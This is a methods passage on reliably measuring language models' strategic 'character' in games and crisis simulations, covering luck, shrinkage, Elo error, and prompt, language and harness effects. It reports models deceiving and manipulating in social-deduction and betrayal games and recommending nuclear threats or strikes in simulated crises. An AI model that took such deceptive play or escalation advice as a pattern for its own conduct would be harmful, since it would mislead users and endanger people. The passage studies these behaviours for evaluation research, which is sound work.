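Bad records need the same caution as good ones. Liang highlights that three of the eleven models in the battle royale never won a game. Grok 4.1 Fast won thirteen of the thirty games, far more than luck would explain, leaving seventeen wins for the other ten models. If those ten had been equally good, one or two would still have won nothing, so three is not surprising.

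### Fresh episodes for labels chosen afterwards

A label chosen after reading the transcripts will fit them, so the same episodes can't confirm it. Payne writes that the three personalities "emerged from the tournament", which is a good way to find a hypothesis, but testing it requires new games.

Foaster ran a Werewolf tournament between language models and published a character profile of each model as a wolf, illustrated with scenes from its games. It described Gemini 2.5 Flash as "a deferential crowd-follower" and Kimi-K2 as "a high-variance showman". Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini have identical descriptions, which include the phrase "a bloc-building enforcer who chases momentum". This may be a copying error, but if both descriptions are right, they don't distinguish the two models.

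To test a profile, a researcher has to turn it into something countable. Foaster writes that when a Flash wolf runs for mayor, its partner votes for it and the two form an isolated bloc, and that this happens in most games. That claim is nearly testable. Before running new games and counting the blocs, the researcher would write down how often they should appear among Flash wolves and among other models' wolves.

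A vaguer profile needs a different test, such as giving readers 20 new transcripts without the models' names and asking them to match each to one of seven profiles. A reader who guessed would get about three right on average, and would get seven or more right less than 2% of the time. The transcripts should contain only moves or paraphrased messages, because readers might otherwise recognise a model by its writing style.

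If new episodes are too expensive, the researcher can set aside half of the original episodes before anyone reads them, choose the labels from the other half, and test those labels on the half set aside.

Striking scenes can mislead in the same way as striking averages. Patel describes a game of Blood on the Clocktower in which GPT-6 Astra, playing the leader of the evil team, posed as an honest investigator and accused a teammate. The teammate had volunteered to be sacrificed, and the execution made the leader the most trusted player. This shows that Astra can play this way, but finding out how often it does would require a count over all its games on the evil team.

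### Stabilisation points in baseball

The baseball researcher Russell Carleton wanted to know how many plate appearances (turns at bat) a player needed to be included in a study. As he explains in Baseball Prospectus (2017), his method resembles the split-half test, repeated with different sample sizes until the correlation reaches 0.70. He chose 0.70 because its square is about one half, and he admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In his chart, strikeouts reached that threshold at 60 plate appearances.

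Derek Carty repeated the study for Baseball Prospectus in 2011. He split the plate appearances at random and looked for a correlation of 0.50, which matches the definition of a stabilisation point as k. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* calls the same number the regression constant. Carty counted only the relevant opportunities for each statistic, such as balls hit into play:

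| Statistic | Opportunities needed | Seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts | 100 | 0.2 |
| Home runs | 143 | 0.3 |
| Walks (unintentional) | 168 | 0.3 |
| Times hit by a pitch | 501 | 0.8 |
| Singles | 959 | 2.1 |
| Hits on balls in play | 1,126 | 2.4 |

According to Carleton, the statistics that stabilise quickly are usually those that the player controls. A batter decides whether to swing, but whether a ball in play becomes a hit depends partly on fielders and odd bounces. A model's choices, such as whether to bluff, may likewise stabilise sooner than its results, which also depend on its opponents. Carleton adds that players can change how they make the decisions they control from one day to the next.

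The quality of the labels matters too. Line drives took 795 opportunities to stabilise in one company's records and 979 in another's, perhaps because the first company classified them more accurately. Carleton had found line drives the fastest of the batted-ball statistics to stabilise, whereas Carty found them the slowest. Carty couldn't find a stabilisation point for stolen-base success. The correlation stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 at every sample size, and the implied points ranged from 30 to 450 attempts.

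A baseball statistic becomes reliable gradually, though many baseball writers treat it as noise before its stabilisation point and as truth after it. Carty points out that 99 plate appearances are almost exactly as informative as 100. At the stabilisation point, the best estimate is only halfway between the player's own record and the league average. With three times as many appearances, the player's record gets 75% of the weight. Pemstein and Dolinar, in *A New Way to Look at Sample Size*, also find no single point at which a statistic becomes reliable, and they note that even an unreliable one contains some information.

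Carleton's main complaint is that articles about stabilised statistics mostly cover players whose numbers have suddenly changed, and these players are the most likely to have been lucky or unlucky. Writers choose them because a star who keeps playing well isn't news. Carleton also found that strikeout rates in successive blocks of 60 plate appearances correlate at only about 0.50, and that the correlation reaches 0.70 with blocks of about 150.

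Much of the drop from 0.70 to 0.50 may simply come from how Carleton calculated the sample size, although he attributes it to changed circumstances such as new pitchers and injuries. Pemstein and Dolinar report that he found the sample size at which a reliability measure called Cronbach's alpha reached 0.70 and then halved that size. Alpha describes the whole sample, so the chart's 60 should probably be 120. In that case k is about 51, and a block of 60 has a reliability of only 0.54 even when nothing changes. Carleton defended the halving in a comment on their article, arguing that alpha compares one half of a sample with the other, but alpha is already scaled up to the full sample. His data also suggest that changed circumstances mattered little, because the first block of a season correlated about equally well with every later block.

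Anyone borrowing a stabilisation point therefore needs to check which threshold and sample size it refers to. Taking the chart's 60 as k gives a value fairly close to 51, but only because the two differences in definition nearly cancel out.

### The spread test

A quick way to check whether a results table contains anything besides luck is to compare its spread with the spread that luck alone would produce:

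variance of true differences ≈ observed variance − variance from luck

In Payne's tournament, Claude won eight games against the other models, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. The average is 6, so the deviations are +2, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 8, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of models) gives a sample variance of 4.

Now suppose that coin tosses had decided every game. Each model played twelve games against the others, so the variance of its number of wins would be 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3. Every win for one model is a loss for another, so the wins always total 18 and average exactly 6. The three squared deviations from 6 would therefore add up to 3 × 3 = 9 on average, and dividing by 2 gives an expected sample variance of 4.5. The observed variance of 4 is below that, whereas comparing it with 3 would wrongly suggest that a little real skill is left over.

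The observed variance of 4 is slightly less than that, so the win table shows no detectable difference in skill. About 47% of coin-toss tournaments with this schedule would produce a spread at least as wide. With only three models, luck would remain a plausible explanation unless the wins were split something like 10, 6 and 2.

By contrast, Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches of the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War, with 18 per system, which implies 19 systems. Some are the same model at different effort settings. The top ten won 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 12, 11, 9 and 9 matches. Even if the other nine had shared the remaining 42 wins equally, the variance in wins would be about 22, compared with about 4.75 if every match were a coin toss. At least three quarters of the variance therefore reflects real differences in skill.

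Win totals don't measure style, but the spread test also works on counts of a behaviour. The three models' counts of seats with strategic threats (9, 5 and 4) have a variance of 7, about twice the 3.4 expected from luck if all three had the same rate. Luck alone would produce a spread this wide about one time in seven, so this test is as inconclusive as the pairwise comparisons.

### Shrinkage towards the group average

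If an extreme score is partly luck, the best estimate of the true rate lies closer to the average. *Shrinkage* moves it there in proportion to its unreliability:

estimate = group average + R × (observed score − group average)

Efron and Morris tested this on their 18 batters. They estimated that luck produced 79% of the variance between the players' early averages, which makes R equal to 0.21. (The spread test would put the share of luck at 89%. Their formula lowers it to allow for the variance being itself an estimate from only 18 players.) Here are six of the players:

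| Player | First 45 at-bats | Estimate after shrinkage | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The shrunken estimates were closer than the early averages to the later results for 15 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was 3.5 times smaller. Robinson's early average was 0.080 too high, while his shrunken estimate was off by 0.012.

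The calculation for a language model is the same. Suppose a model bluffs in 9 of 12 episodes, the group average is 40%, and k is 20. Then R is 12/(12 + 20) = 0.375, and the estimate is 40% + 0.375 × 35 points, or about 53%. Adding 20 imaginary episodes in which the model bluffs at the group's average rate gives the same estimate. Those episodes contain 8 bluffs, so the total is 17 bluffs in 32 episodes.

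If the group's true rates follow a Beta distribution, the 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 36% to 70%. The model probably bluffs more than average. The estimate depends on k, which is hard to measure. It would be 65% with a k of 5 and 48% with a k of 43.

Shrinkage makes the biggest practical difference when a researcher decides how many fresh episodes to run. Showing that a model bluffs more than 40% of the time takes about 14 episodes if its true rate is 75%, but about 110 if its true rate is 53%. At the lower rate, a researcher who believed the 9 out of 12 and ran 14 new episodes would have only about a one-in-seven chance of confirming the real difference.

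The correction also helps when models have played different numbers of episodes. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated how common the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced that estimate to about 4%. The second-highest city, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. A model that tops a leaderboard after five episodes may drop in the same way once its score is corrected.

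### When shrinkage misleads

Shrinkage reduces total error across a group but can worsen the estimate for a truly unusual member. Clemente's shrunken average of .290 was 56 points too low, slightly worse than his raw .400, which was 54 points too high. Efron and Morris had included him for this reason, knowing from earlier years that he was an exceptional hitter.

They also tried limiting how far shrinkage could move any one estimate. A mild limit gave Clemente .334 and a smaller total error than full shrinkage. A stricter one gave him .351, almost exactly right, but increased the total error. Researchers should also use any earlier evidence that a model is unusual, provided it comes from the same setup. Even without such evidence, more episodes solve the problem, because they bring R closer to 1. If the model in the example had bluffed in 150 of 200 episodes, shrinkage would lower the estimate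 only from 75% to 72%.

The choice of comparison group can cause larger errors. If the group average were 70% instead of 40%, the model that bluffed in 9 of 12 episodes would get an estimate of 72% instead of 53%. A new version of a model might belong with its developer's earlier models or with other companies' current ones, so the researcher should choose the group before seeing the result. An average is also a poor target if the group consists of two clusters, such as models that almost always bluff and models that almost never do, because shrinkage then moves every estimate towards a rate that no model in the group is near.

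### Elo ratings and their error

Many tournaments publish Elo ratings instead of win counts. The system comes from chess and turns the gap D between two players' ratings into an expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo rating gap of 0 means an expected win rate of 50%, a gap of 100 means 64% for the higher-rated player, and a gap of 200 means 76%. Traditional Elo updates the ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects them. A *Bradley-Terry model* fits all the results at once. The Blood on the Clocktower leaderboard Clocktower Radio switched to this model in April 2026, and its *Changelog* (2026) describes the new ratings as similar to the old ones but more stable.

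After n games between evenly matched players, the standard error of the win rate is 50/√n percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 6.95 Elo points, so the standard error of the rating gap is about 347/√n Elo points, or 100 after twelve games and 35 after a hundred. Claude's 8–4 record in Payne's tournament corresponds to a lead of 120 points over its opponents, with a standard error of slightly more than 100.

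The error is larger for lopsided pairs. At a 92% win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about 24 Elo points, so the standard error is about 640/√n.

In each of the 386 games in Patel's Clocktower tournament, one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team, so each game is one observation, however many players it has. The gap of about 430 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 is too large to be luck under any reasonable division of the games among the models. If ten models had shared the games evenly, each would have played about 77, and the gap between two similar models would have a standard error of about 56 points. Gaps of 50 or 100 points between neighbours in that ranking could easily be luck.

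Clocktower Radio publishes its margins of error, and they agree reasonably well with the formula. For Grok 4.1 Fast, which played 87 matches of two games each, the formula gives a 95% margin of 52 points and the site reports 46. Kimi K2.6 leads the table at 1747 ± 105, and Claude Opus 4.6 is eighth at 1636 ± 77. If the two errors are independent, the 111-point gap has a margin of about 130, so first and eighth place are statistically indistinguishable.

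### What a single rating hides

An overall rating averages over roles that may need different abilities, such as lying and catching liars in Clocktower. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advantage in Patel's tournament came from the good role, in which its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. In the evil role, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal. Astra's high rating is therefore much weaker evidence of a talent for lying than the benchmark's title suggests.

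Clocktower Radio's table shows win rates by role. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro are only four rating points apart, but Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. The gap between roles is 28 points larger for MiMo than for Kimi, but Kimi played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so the standard error of that difference is about 16 points. Even this contrast could be luck, so the results don't establish that Kimi is the better liar and MiMo the better detective.

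Foaster's Werewolf benchmark rates models separately as wolves and as villagers. GPT-5 has a wolf rating of 1508, while six other models are between 1103 and 1172. The first round had seven models and ten matches per pair with balanced roles, which suggests about 30 games per model as wolves and a standard error of about 63 points. The Decoder reports ten games *per role* for each pair, which would mean 60 games and a standard error of 45 points. With either number of games, GPT-5's lead over those six is too large to be luck, but the six are too close together to rank.

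Using ratings also means assuming that one number per model is enough to predict every pairing. Suppose model A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. All three would have the same rating, so the ratings would wrongly predict 50% for every pair. This can happen when the models have very different styles, which the ratings would not reveal. For example, a bluffer might exploit a cautious player but lose to one who always calls the bluff.

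Payne's tournament is too small to detect such patterns. Ratings fitted to the overall results predict that Claude would win 4.3 of its six games against Gemini and 3.7 of its six against GPT-5.2. It won five and three, which is consistent with the ratings. A pair of models would need to play about 19 games to detect that one wins 80% of the time when the ratings predict 50%. Researchers should therefore publish the results for every pair, by role, alongside the ratings.

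It takes many episodes to play every pair that often, but some pairs need fewer games than others. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that gives more matches to the pairs whose order is still uncertain. In a suite of ten games, it used about 62% fewer episodes. It counted each episode in the two team games as four records, which overstated the reduction there, but the reduction across the other eight games was also about 62%.

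Such a schedule is better for ranking models than for describing how they play. If a pair gets few further games after a lopsided start, the measured gap will often stay exaggerated, because later games would probably have narrowed it. A researcher who wants to describe a model's style should first give every pair a minimum number of games.

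## Varying the prompt, the scenario and the harness

Running thousands of episodes in one setup can bring a score's reliability close to 1, but the score still applies only to that setup. To measure the setup's effect, several research teams have varied the wording, the language, the length of the game or the harness while keeping the models the same. Some of these changes affected behaviour more than switching models did.

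### Wording, country and answer order

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) turned 151 scenarios about nuclear policy into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding extra sentences. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

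The country being advised affected the nuclear share more than the choice of model did. Averaged over all eight models, the share was 10% when they advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. The gap between the most and least nuclear-prone models was 15 points, compared with 21 points between the two countries. Extra sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic strike was possible had a smaller effect. They raised DeepSeek's share by 8.3 points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1, and had no significant effect on the other five.

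The country also changed which model looked most restrained. ERNIE had the lowest nuclear share for five of the nine countries, Llama for the United States and Russia, and Claude for Israel and North Korea. GLM had the highest share for every country except Israel, so the claim that GLM recommends nuclear options more than the others is much safer than the claim that ERNIE recommends them least.

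The order of the answer options can affect a model's choices. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run to check whether models favoured a position. The effect was small in the crisis scenarios, but in the arms-control scenarios, which had only two options, Llama picked the second one 65% of the time. Moving an answer from first to second place raised its share by about 30 points on average (65% minus 35%). Shuffling cancels this effect, but with a fixed order it would have looked like a preference for or against cooperation.

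The answer options can also make a model appear to have a strategic character. GLM refused to cooperate on arms control in 72% of its answers, and Gemini in 69%. But when Jensen and colleagues reran three arms-control prompts with "None of the above" added, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A model that would cooperate under certain conditions may look uncooperative if it can only answer yes or no.

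### Rewording compared with rerunning

Part of the variation in these answers is chance. When the same crisis prompt was run five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) compared this kind of variation with the effect of rewording the prompt. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a president during a crisis over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words, and a program scored how much two answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones.

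The rewording test gave each of the four OpenAI models 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, once each, at temperature 0. The answers varied about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, except that GPT-4's varied less. They varied clearly less than repeated answers at 1.0, the default. Changing the crisis, the adviser's role and the country made the answers vary more, for most of the models as much as repeated answers at 0.6 to 0.8.

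At normal temperatures, rewording the prompt changed a single answer less than random sampling did. Rewording can still matter more for a claim about a model's character, because repeated runs of one wording average out the sampling randomness but not the effect of the wording. The score measures only how different two answers are, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewording would change the rate of escalation. Twenty rewordings could produce quite different plans that are all equally aggressive.

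### The language of the prompt

Translation is a more drastic rewording that should still leave the decision unchanged. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a ten-round contest between two fictional countries. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Each model made the decision 30 times in each of four languages and three scenarios, in which its side was losing, level or winning.

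These are some of the launch rates:

| Model and scenario | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, level | 83% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

When the two sides are level, Sonnet looks at least as ready to launch as DeepSeek in English but launches far less often in Japanese. When the models are already winning, French lowers Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 0% and raises Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%. A researcher therefore can't correct for language by adjusting every model's rate by the same amount.

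Comparing each of the other languages with English for every model and scenario takes 81 tests. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, Sonnet's drops in Japanese shown in the table remain significant, as does Gemini Pro's rise in French, but Gemini Pro's drop in Japanese (p = 0.002) does not.

Part of the effect could come from the translations, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced. To check this, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. In the winning scenario, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The prompts were otherwise identical, so translation cannot explain this gap.

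Another result from the same test is an even bigger problem for measuring character. With the English prompt and no instruction about language, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, which seems to add nothing, raised the rate to 93%. With 30 runs per condition, the margin of error on that 53-point rise is about 20 points.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent concludes that language affects only models that already hesitate in English. That may be right, but a model that launches in 100% of English runs can't launch more often in another language, and a small decrease is hard to detect with 30 runs. A scenario in which those five models launched about half the time would test the idea better.

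### The length of the game

So Long Sucker is a four-player game from 1950, designed so that a player must eventually betray an ally to win. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports 146 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. A follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, adds 16 games in which four copies of Gemini played each other, bringing the total to 162. Players started with three, five or seven chips. Games lasted about 17 turns with three chips and about 55 with seven.

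The headline result is a reversal. GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games and Gemini 9%, while Gemini won 90% of the long games and GPT-OSS 10%. But these figures compare short games in which the players were silent with long games in which they could talk, so two things changed at once. The full results separate them:

| Model | Short, silent | Short, talking | Long, silent | Long, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
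| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 33% | 20% | 10% |

The percentages imply 43 games in each short condition and only 10 in each long one. In the silent games, both changes behind the reversal are statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0002 for Gemini's rise and p = 0.01 for GPT-OSS's fall). When the players could talk, there was no reversal, because the two models won about equally often in the short games. Gemini won a larger share of the long games than of the short ones (p = 0.003), but GPT-OSS's fall from 14 wins in 43 to one in 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Letting the players talk halved GPT-OSS's share of wins in the short games, so communication mattered as well as length.

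Apart Research interprets the reversal as evidence that deception grows with complexity and that simple tests underestimate it. However, the clearest reversal occurred in games where nobody could send a deceptive message. Players can still betray each other through their moves, but a win rate doesn't show how often they did. The project counted 237 manipulative phrases from Gemini but didn't break them down by length of game, and a game with three times as many turns gives a model more chances to produce them. The results show that the models' relative skill depends on the length of the game.

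Changing the opponents had a large effect on style. Gemini mentioned a "rotation", an arrangement for taking turns fairly, 12 times in the 146 mixed games and 377 times in the 16 games against its own copies. In the follow-up games against human players, humans won 88.4% of the time. The three AI players in each game won 3.9% on average, so Gemini's win rate of 3.7% was close to that of the typical model.

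### The harness

A harness affects play through the information it displays, the advice it gives and the way it handles mistakes. The Diplomacy harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* affects play in all three ways. It turns the board into text and lists the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres (the territories that players need to win) and every legal move for each unit. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or sends an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold its position. A model that responds slowly or sends invalid orders could therefore look peaceful when the harness issued the hold orders.

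Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, initially gave hold orders 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the prompt three times, pushing harder for attack each time, and the hold rate fell to 45.8%, 40.8% and finally 24.1%. The last version told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With that prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France instead of three of ten (p = 0.02).

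These prompts asked for aggression, so the aggressive play isn't surprising. But the results show that the hold rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, and someone who saw only the last version might call Mistral-Small bold. To avoid this bias when comparing models, the researchers went back to a prompt with minimal instructions. They credit both the display and the prompts with enabling small models to finish games reliably, but the three-step comparison doesn't measure the display's effect separately.

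They also switched off negotiation for two of the strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. On a score that rewards survival, territory and early wins, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021) and by 0.65 points with it (p = 0.79). The researchers suggest that o3's promises to allies hold it back when players can talk, but twenty games per condition are too few to show that negotiation changed its lead. Only the lead without negotiation is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two leads differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the difference between the leads is 2.45 points with a standard error of about 2.7.

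Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, compared the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a test in which models handle requests from simulated customers. Three models attempted the same 15 retail tasks once with each harness. GPT-4o solved 10 tasks with one harness and 6 with another, a drop of 27 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each dropped by 20 points between the same two harnesses.

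None of these drops is statistically significant by itself. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with the better harness and two only with the worse one, which gives a p-value of 0.29. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with an unchanged harness, its score rose from 73% to 87%, so chance alone can move a score by 13 points. If the harness does change GPT-4o's score by 27 points, an experiment would need about 56 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. All three models did worst with the same harness, so there may be a real difference, but the three results are not independent because they come from the same 15 tasks.

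Their other experiment shows more clearly that a harness can hide differences between models. Seven models had to collect trade records from a data service that produced errors and duplicates. The original harness retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, and the submitted data was identical for all seven models on all five seeds. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their average accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. A game harness that corrects bad moves or recommends good ones could have the same effect.

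### A stable level and a stable response

In the experiments so far, claims about character look fragile, but some patterns survive a change of setup. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple war game. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent pays best, mutual peace comes next, and being attacked while peaceful is worst. In the basic version, two copies of a model play without knowing how long the game will last. Chupilkin varied this by adding a third player, telling the players that the game has ten periods, or letting them send messages.

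Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. Chupilkin's published averages and changes imply these shares of games ending in war:

| Model | Basic version | Third player | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

A model has a *stable level* if its rate of a behaviour, or its position relative to other models, stays much the same when the setup changes. It has a *stable response* if a particular change in the setup moves the behaviour in the same direction each time. A model can have either without the other. Sonnet's rate of war ranges from 0% to 100%, so its absolute level is not stable. Its position is more stable, because it was the least warlike model in three versions and tied with the others in the fourth.

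War was more common with a third player in all four models, although their starting rates were very different. The average rise was 16 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The evidence for each model separately is much weaker. GPT-5's rise of 5 points is one extra war in 20 games, and Gemini's rise is two extra wars. Only Sonnet's rise, from zero to six wars, is significant by itself (p = 0.02).

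Some of the rise would have happened even if no player had changed its behaviour, because three players have more chances to start a war than two. If each copy of GPT-5 Mini attacks half the time, two copies go to war in 75% of games and three in 87.5%. By the same calculation, the average across all four models would rise from 65% to about 71%, but it rose to 81%. The players' behaviour changed too, since 149 of 240 attacked (62%) when there was a third player, compared with 79 of 160 (49%) in the basic version.

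All four models respond this way, so the response is not a distinctive if-then profile of any of them. A difference in its size could be distinctive, but sizes are hard to compare when the starting levels differ this much. GPT-5 could rise by at most 5 points and Sonnet by as many as 100, so Sonnet's larger rise does not mean that it is more sensitive to a third player.

Models can also respond in the same direction but by very different amounts. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with four small models and six cover stories, 100 times for each combination. They measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round deviated from a smooth curve, and found that letting players exchange messages reduced this deviation in most combinations. With a business story, the reduction was 0.40 for Qwen and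 0.05 for Falcon. With a team story, neither model showed a clear effect.

Chupilkin used one wording for each version of the war game, arguing that there is no well-defined population of all possible prompts and that even trivial rewording might create a different game. Both points are fair, but Touchent's results show the risk of relying on one wording. Researchers can test a claim on a limited list of rewordings without claiming that the list covers every possible prompt.

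### Choosing what to vary

A researcher can begin by writing the claim as one sentence that names the behaviour and the situation, such as "model A threatens nuclear strikes more often than model B when it advises a government in a crisis". Some features of the setup define that behaviour and have to stay fixed. Others should be irrelevant if the sentence is true, and these are the ones to vary. A third group could go either way, so the researcher has to decide about them before seeing any results:

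| Treatment | Features for this claim |
|---|---|
| Keep fixed | a crisis between states; nuclear weapons available; freedom to threaten or not; no instruction to be aggressive or peaceful |
| Vary | synonyms and sentence order; order of the options; invented names; language; layout of the game state |
| Decide in advance | which real country the model advises; length of the game and whether the players know it; number of players; opponents; a menu or free-form moves |

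The country, which may seem irrelevant, shows why the last group is necessary. Real nuclear powers have different policies, and models have learned about them. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Different recommendations for different countries may therefore reflect good reasoning. Researchers should vary the country if their claim is about crises in general, and otherwise state which country the claim covers.

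Shrivastava and colleagues varied the wording of their prompt by writing two alternatives for every bullet point and picking one of the three versions at random each time. A prompt with ten bullet points would have 59,049 possible wordings. Somebody who hasn't seen the results should check that the versions still present the same decision, and a fluent speaker should check any translation. Deciding how many versions to run, and how many episodes to give each, takes a separate calculation.

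Mixing all the changes at random shows how much the result varies overall. To find which feature is responsible, researchers can change one at a time, but this can miss combined effects, such as a translation that matters only when the model is also told how to reason. A practical compromise is to mix small changes, such as synonyms and the order of options, and to test larger ones, such as language and harness, separately. Both models should be tested on the same versions.

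The harness should log refusals, timeouts and invalid replies separately from deliberate choices, so that a default move never counts as the model's decision. If one model has many more of these failures than another, the researcher should fix the harness before comparing their characters.

The report should then give the counts for every version as well as the average. In Touchent's scenario with the two sides level, DeepSeek launched far more often than Sonnet in Japanese, and about equally often in the other three languages. The averages over all four languages, 91% for DeepSeek and 74% for Sonnet, would on their own suggest that DeepSeek is generally more willing to launch.

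## Dividing the episodes among prompts, opponents and seeds

Suppose a researcher has ten versions of a prompt and can run 50 episodes per model. Running each version five times takes as many episodes as running one version 50 times, but the two designs support different claims. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues worked out how to compare such designs in a 1972 book on *generalizability theory*. A *G study* first estimates the *variance components*, meaning how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. A *D study* then uses them to predict the reliability of other designs, including ones nobody has run.

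*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates this with a study of disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interaction of survivor and interviewer had a variance almost as large, 1.82, because the interviewers got different impressions of the same people. The interaction of survivor and rater had a variance of only 0.27, and the unexplained variance was 1.58.

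The reliability with two interviewers and two raters was 0.56. The components also predict the reliability if each survivor still received four ratings but from a different mix of people. It would be 0.62 with four interviewers and one rater, but only 0.45 with one interviewer and four raters. In strategy games, models take the place of the survivors, and prompts and opponents take the place of the interviewers and raters.

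### The formula

Suppose every model plays every combination of P prompts and O opponents, with S seeds for each combination. The reliability of the models' average scores is

R = V / (V + A/P + B/O + E/(P × O × S))

- V is the variance between the models' true averages over all the prompts and opponents that the claim covers. A general claim about character depends on this term.
- A is the variance of the interaction between model and prompt. It is large if a rewording makes one model more aggressive and another less so, and only more prompts reduce its effect.
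- B is the variance of the interaction between model and opponent, which only more opponents reduce. The opponent term in Mammadli and colleagues' formula plays the same role for a pair of models.
- E is the chance variance between seeds, which every additional episode reduces.

A model may also react to a particular combination of prompt and opponent. That would add another term, divided by P × O, which the examples below leave out.

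When there is only one prompt and one opponent, and the claim covers only those, reliability reduces to the earlier formula for one setup, n/(n + k). In that case, V, A and B cannot be separated, and all three count as stable differences between the models.

A prompt that makes every model more aggressive by the same amount does not affect R, because the differences between the models stay the same. It does affect a claim about a single model's rate, such as "this model threatens nuclear strikes in 40% of crises". Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, call the error in comparisons *relative* and the error in a rate *absolute*. Absolute error also includes the variance between prompts, divided by the number of prompts, and the variance between opponents, divided by the number of opponents.

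### Fifty episodes with one prompt or many

Suppose V is 1, A is 1 and E is 8, and all episodes use the single opponent that the claim names. For a behaviour that models show in about 30% of episodes, these values would mean that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of roughly 14 percentage points. With one prompt and 50 seeds, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1 + 8/50) = 0.46. With ten prompts and five seeds each, it is 1 / (1 + 1/10 + 8/50) = 0.79.

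| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Reliability across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.50 |

With only one prompt, even unlimited seeds remove just the chance term and leave the interaction with that prompt, so the reliability never exceeds 0.5. Two prompts with 25 seeds each give a reliability above 0.5.

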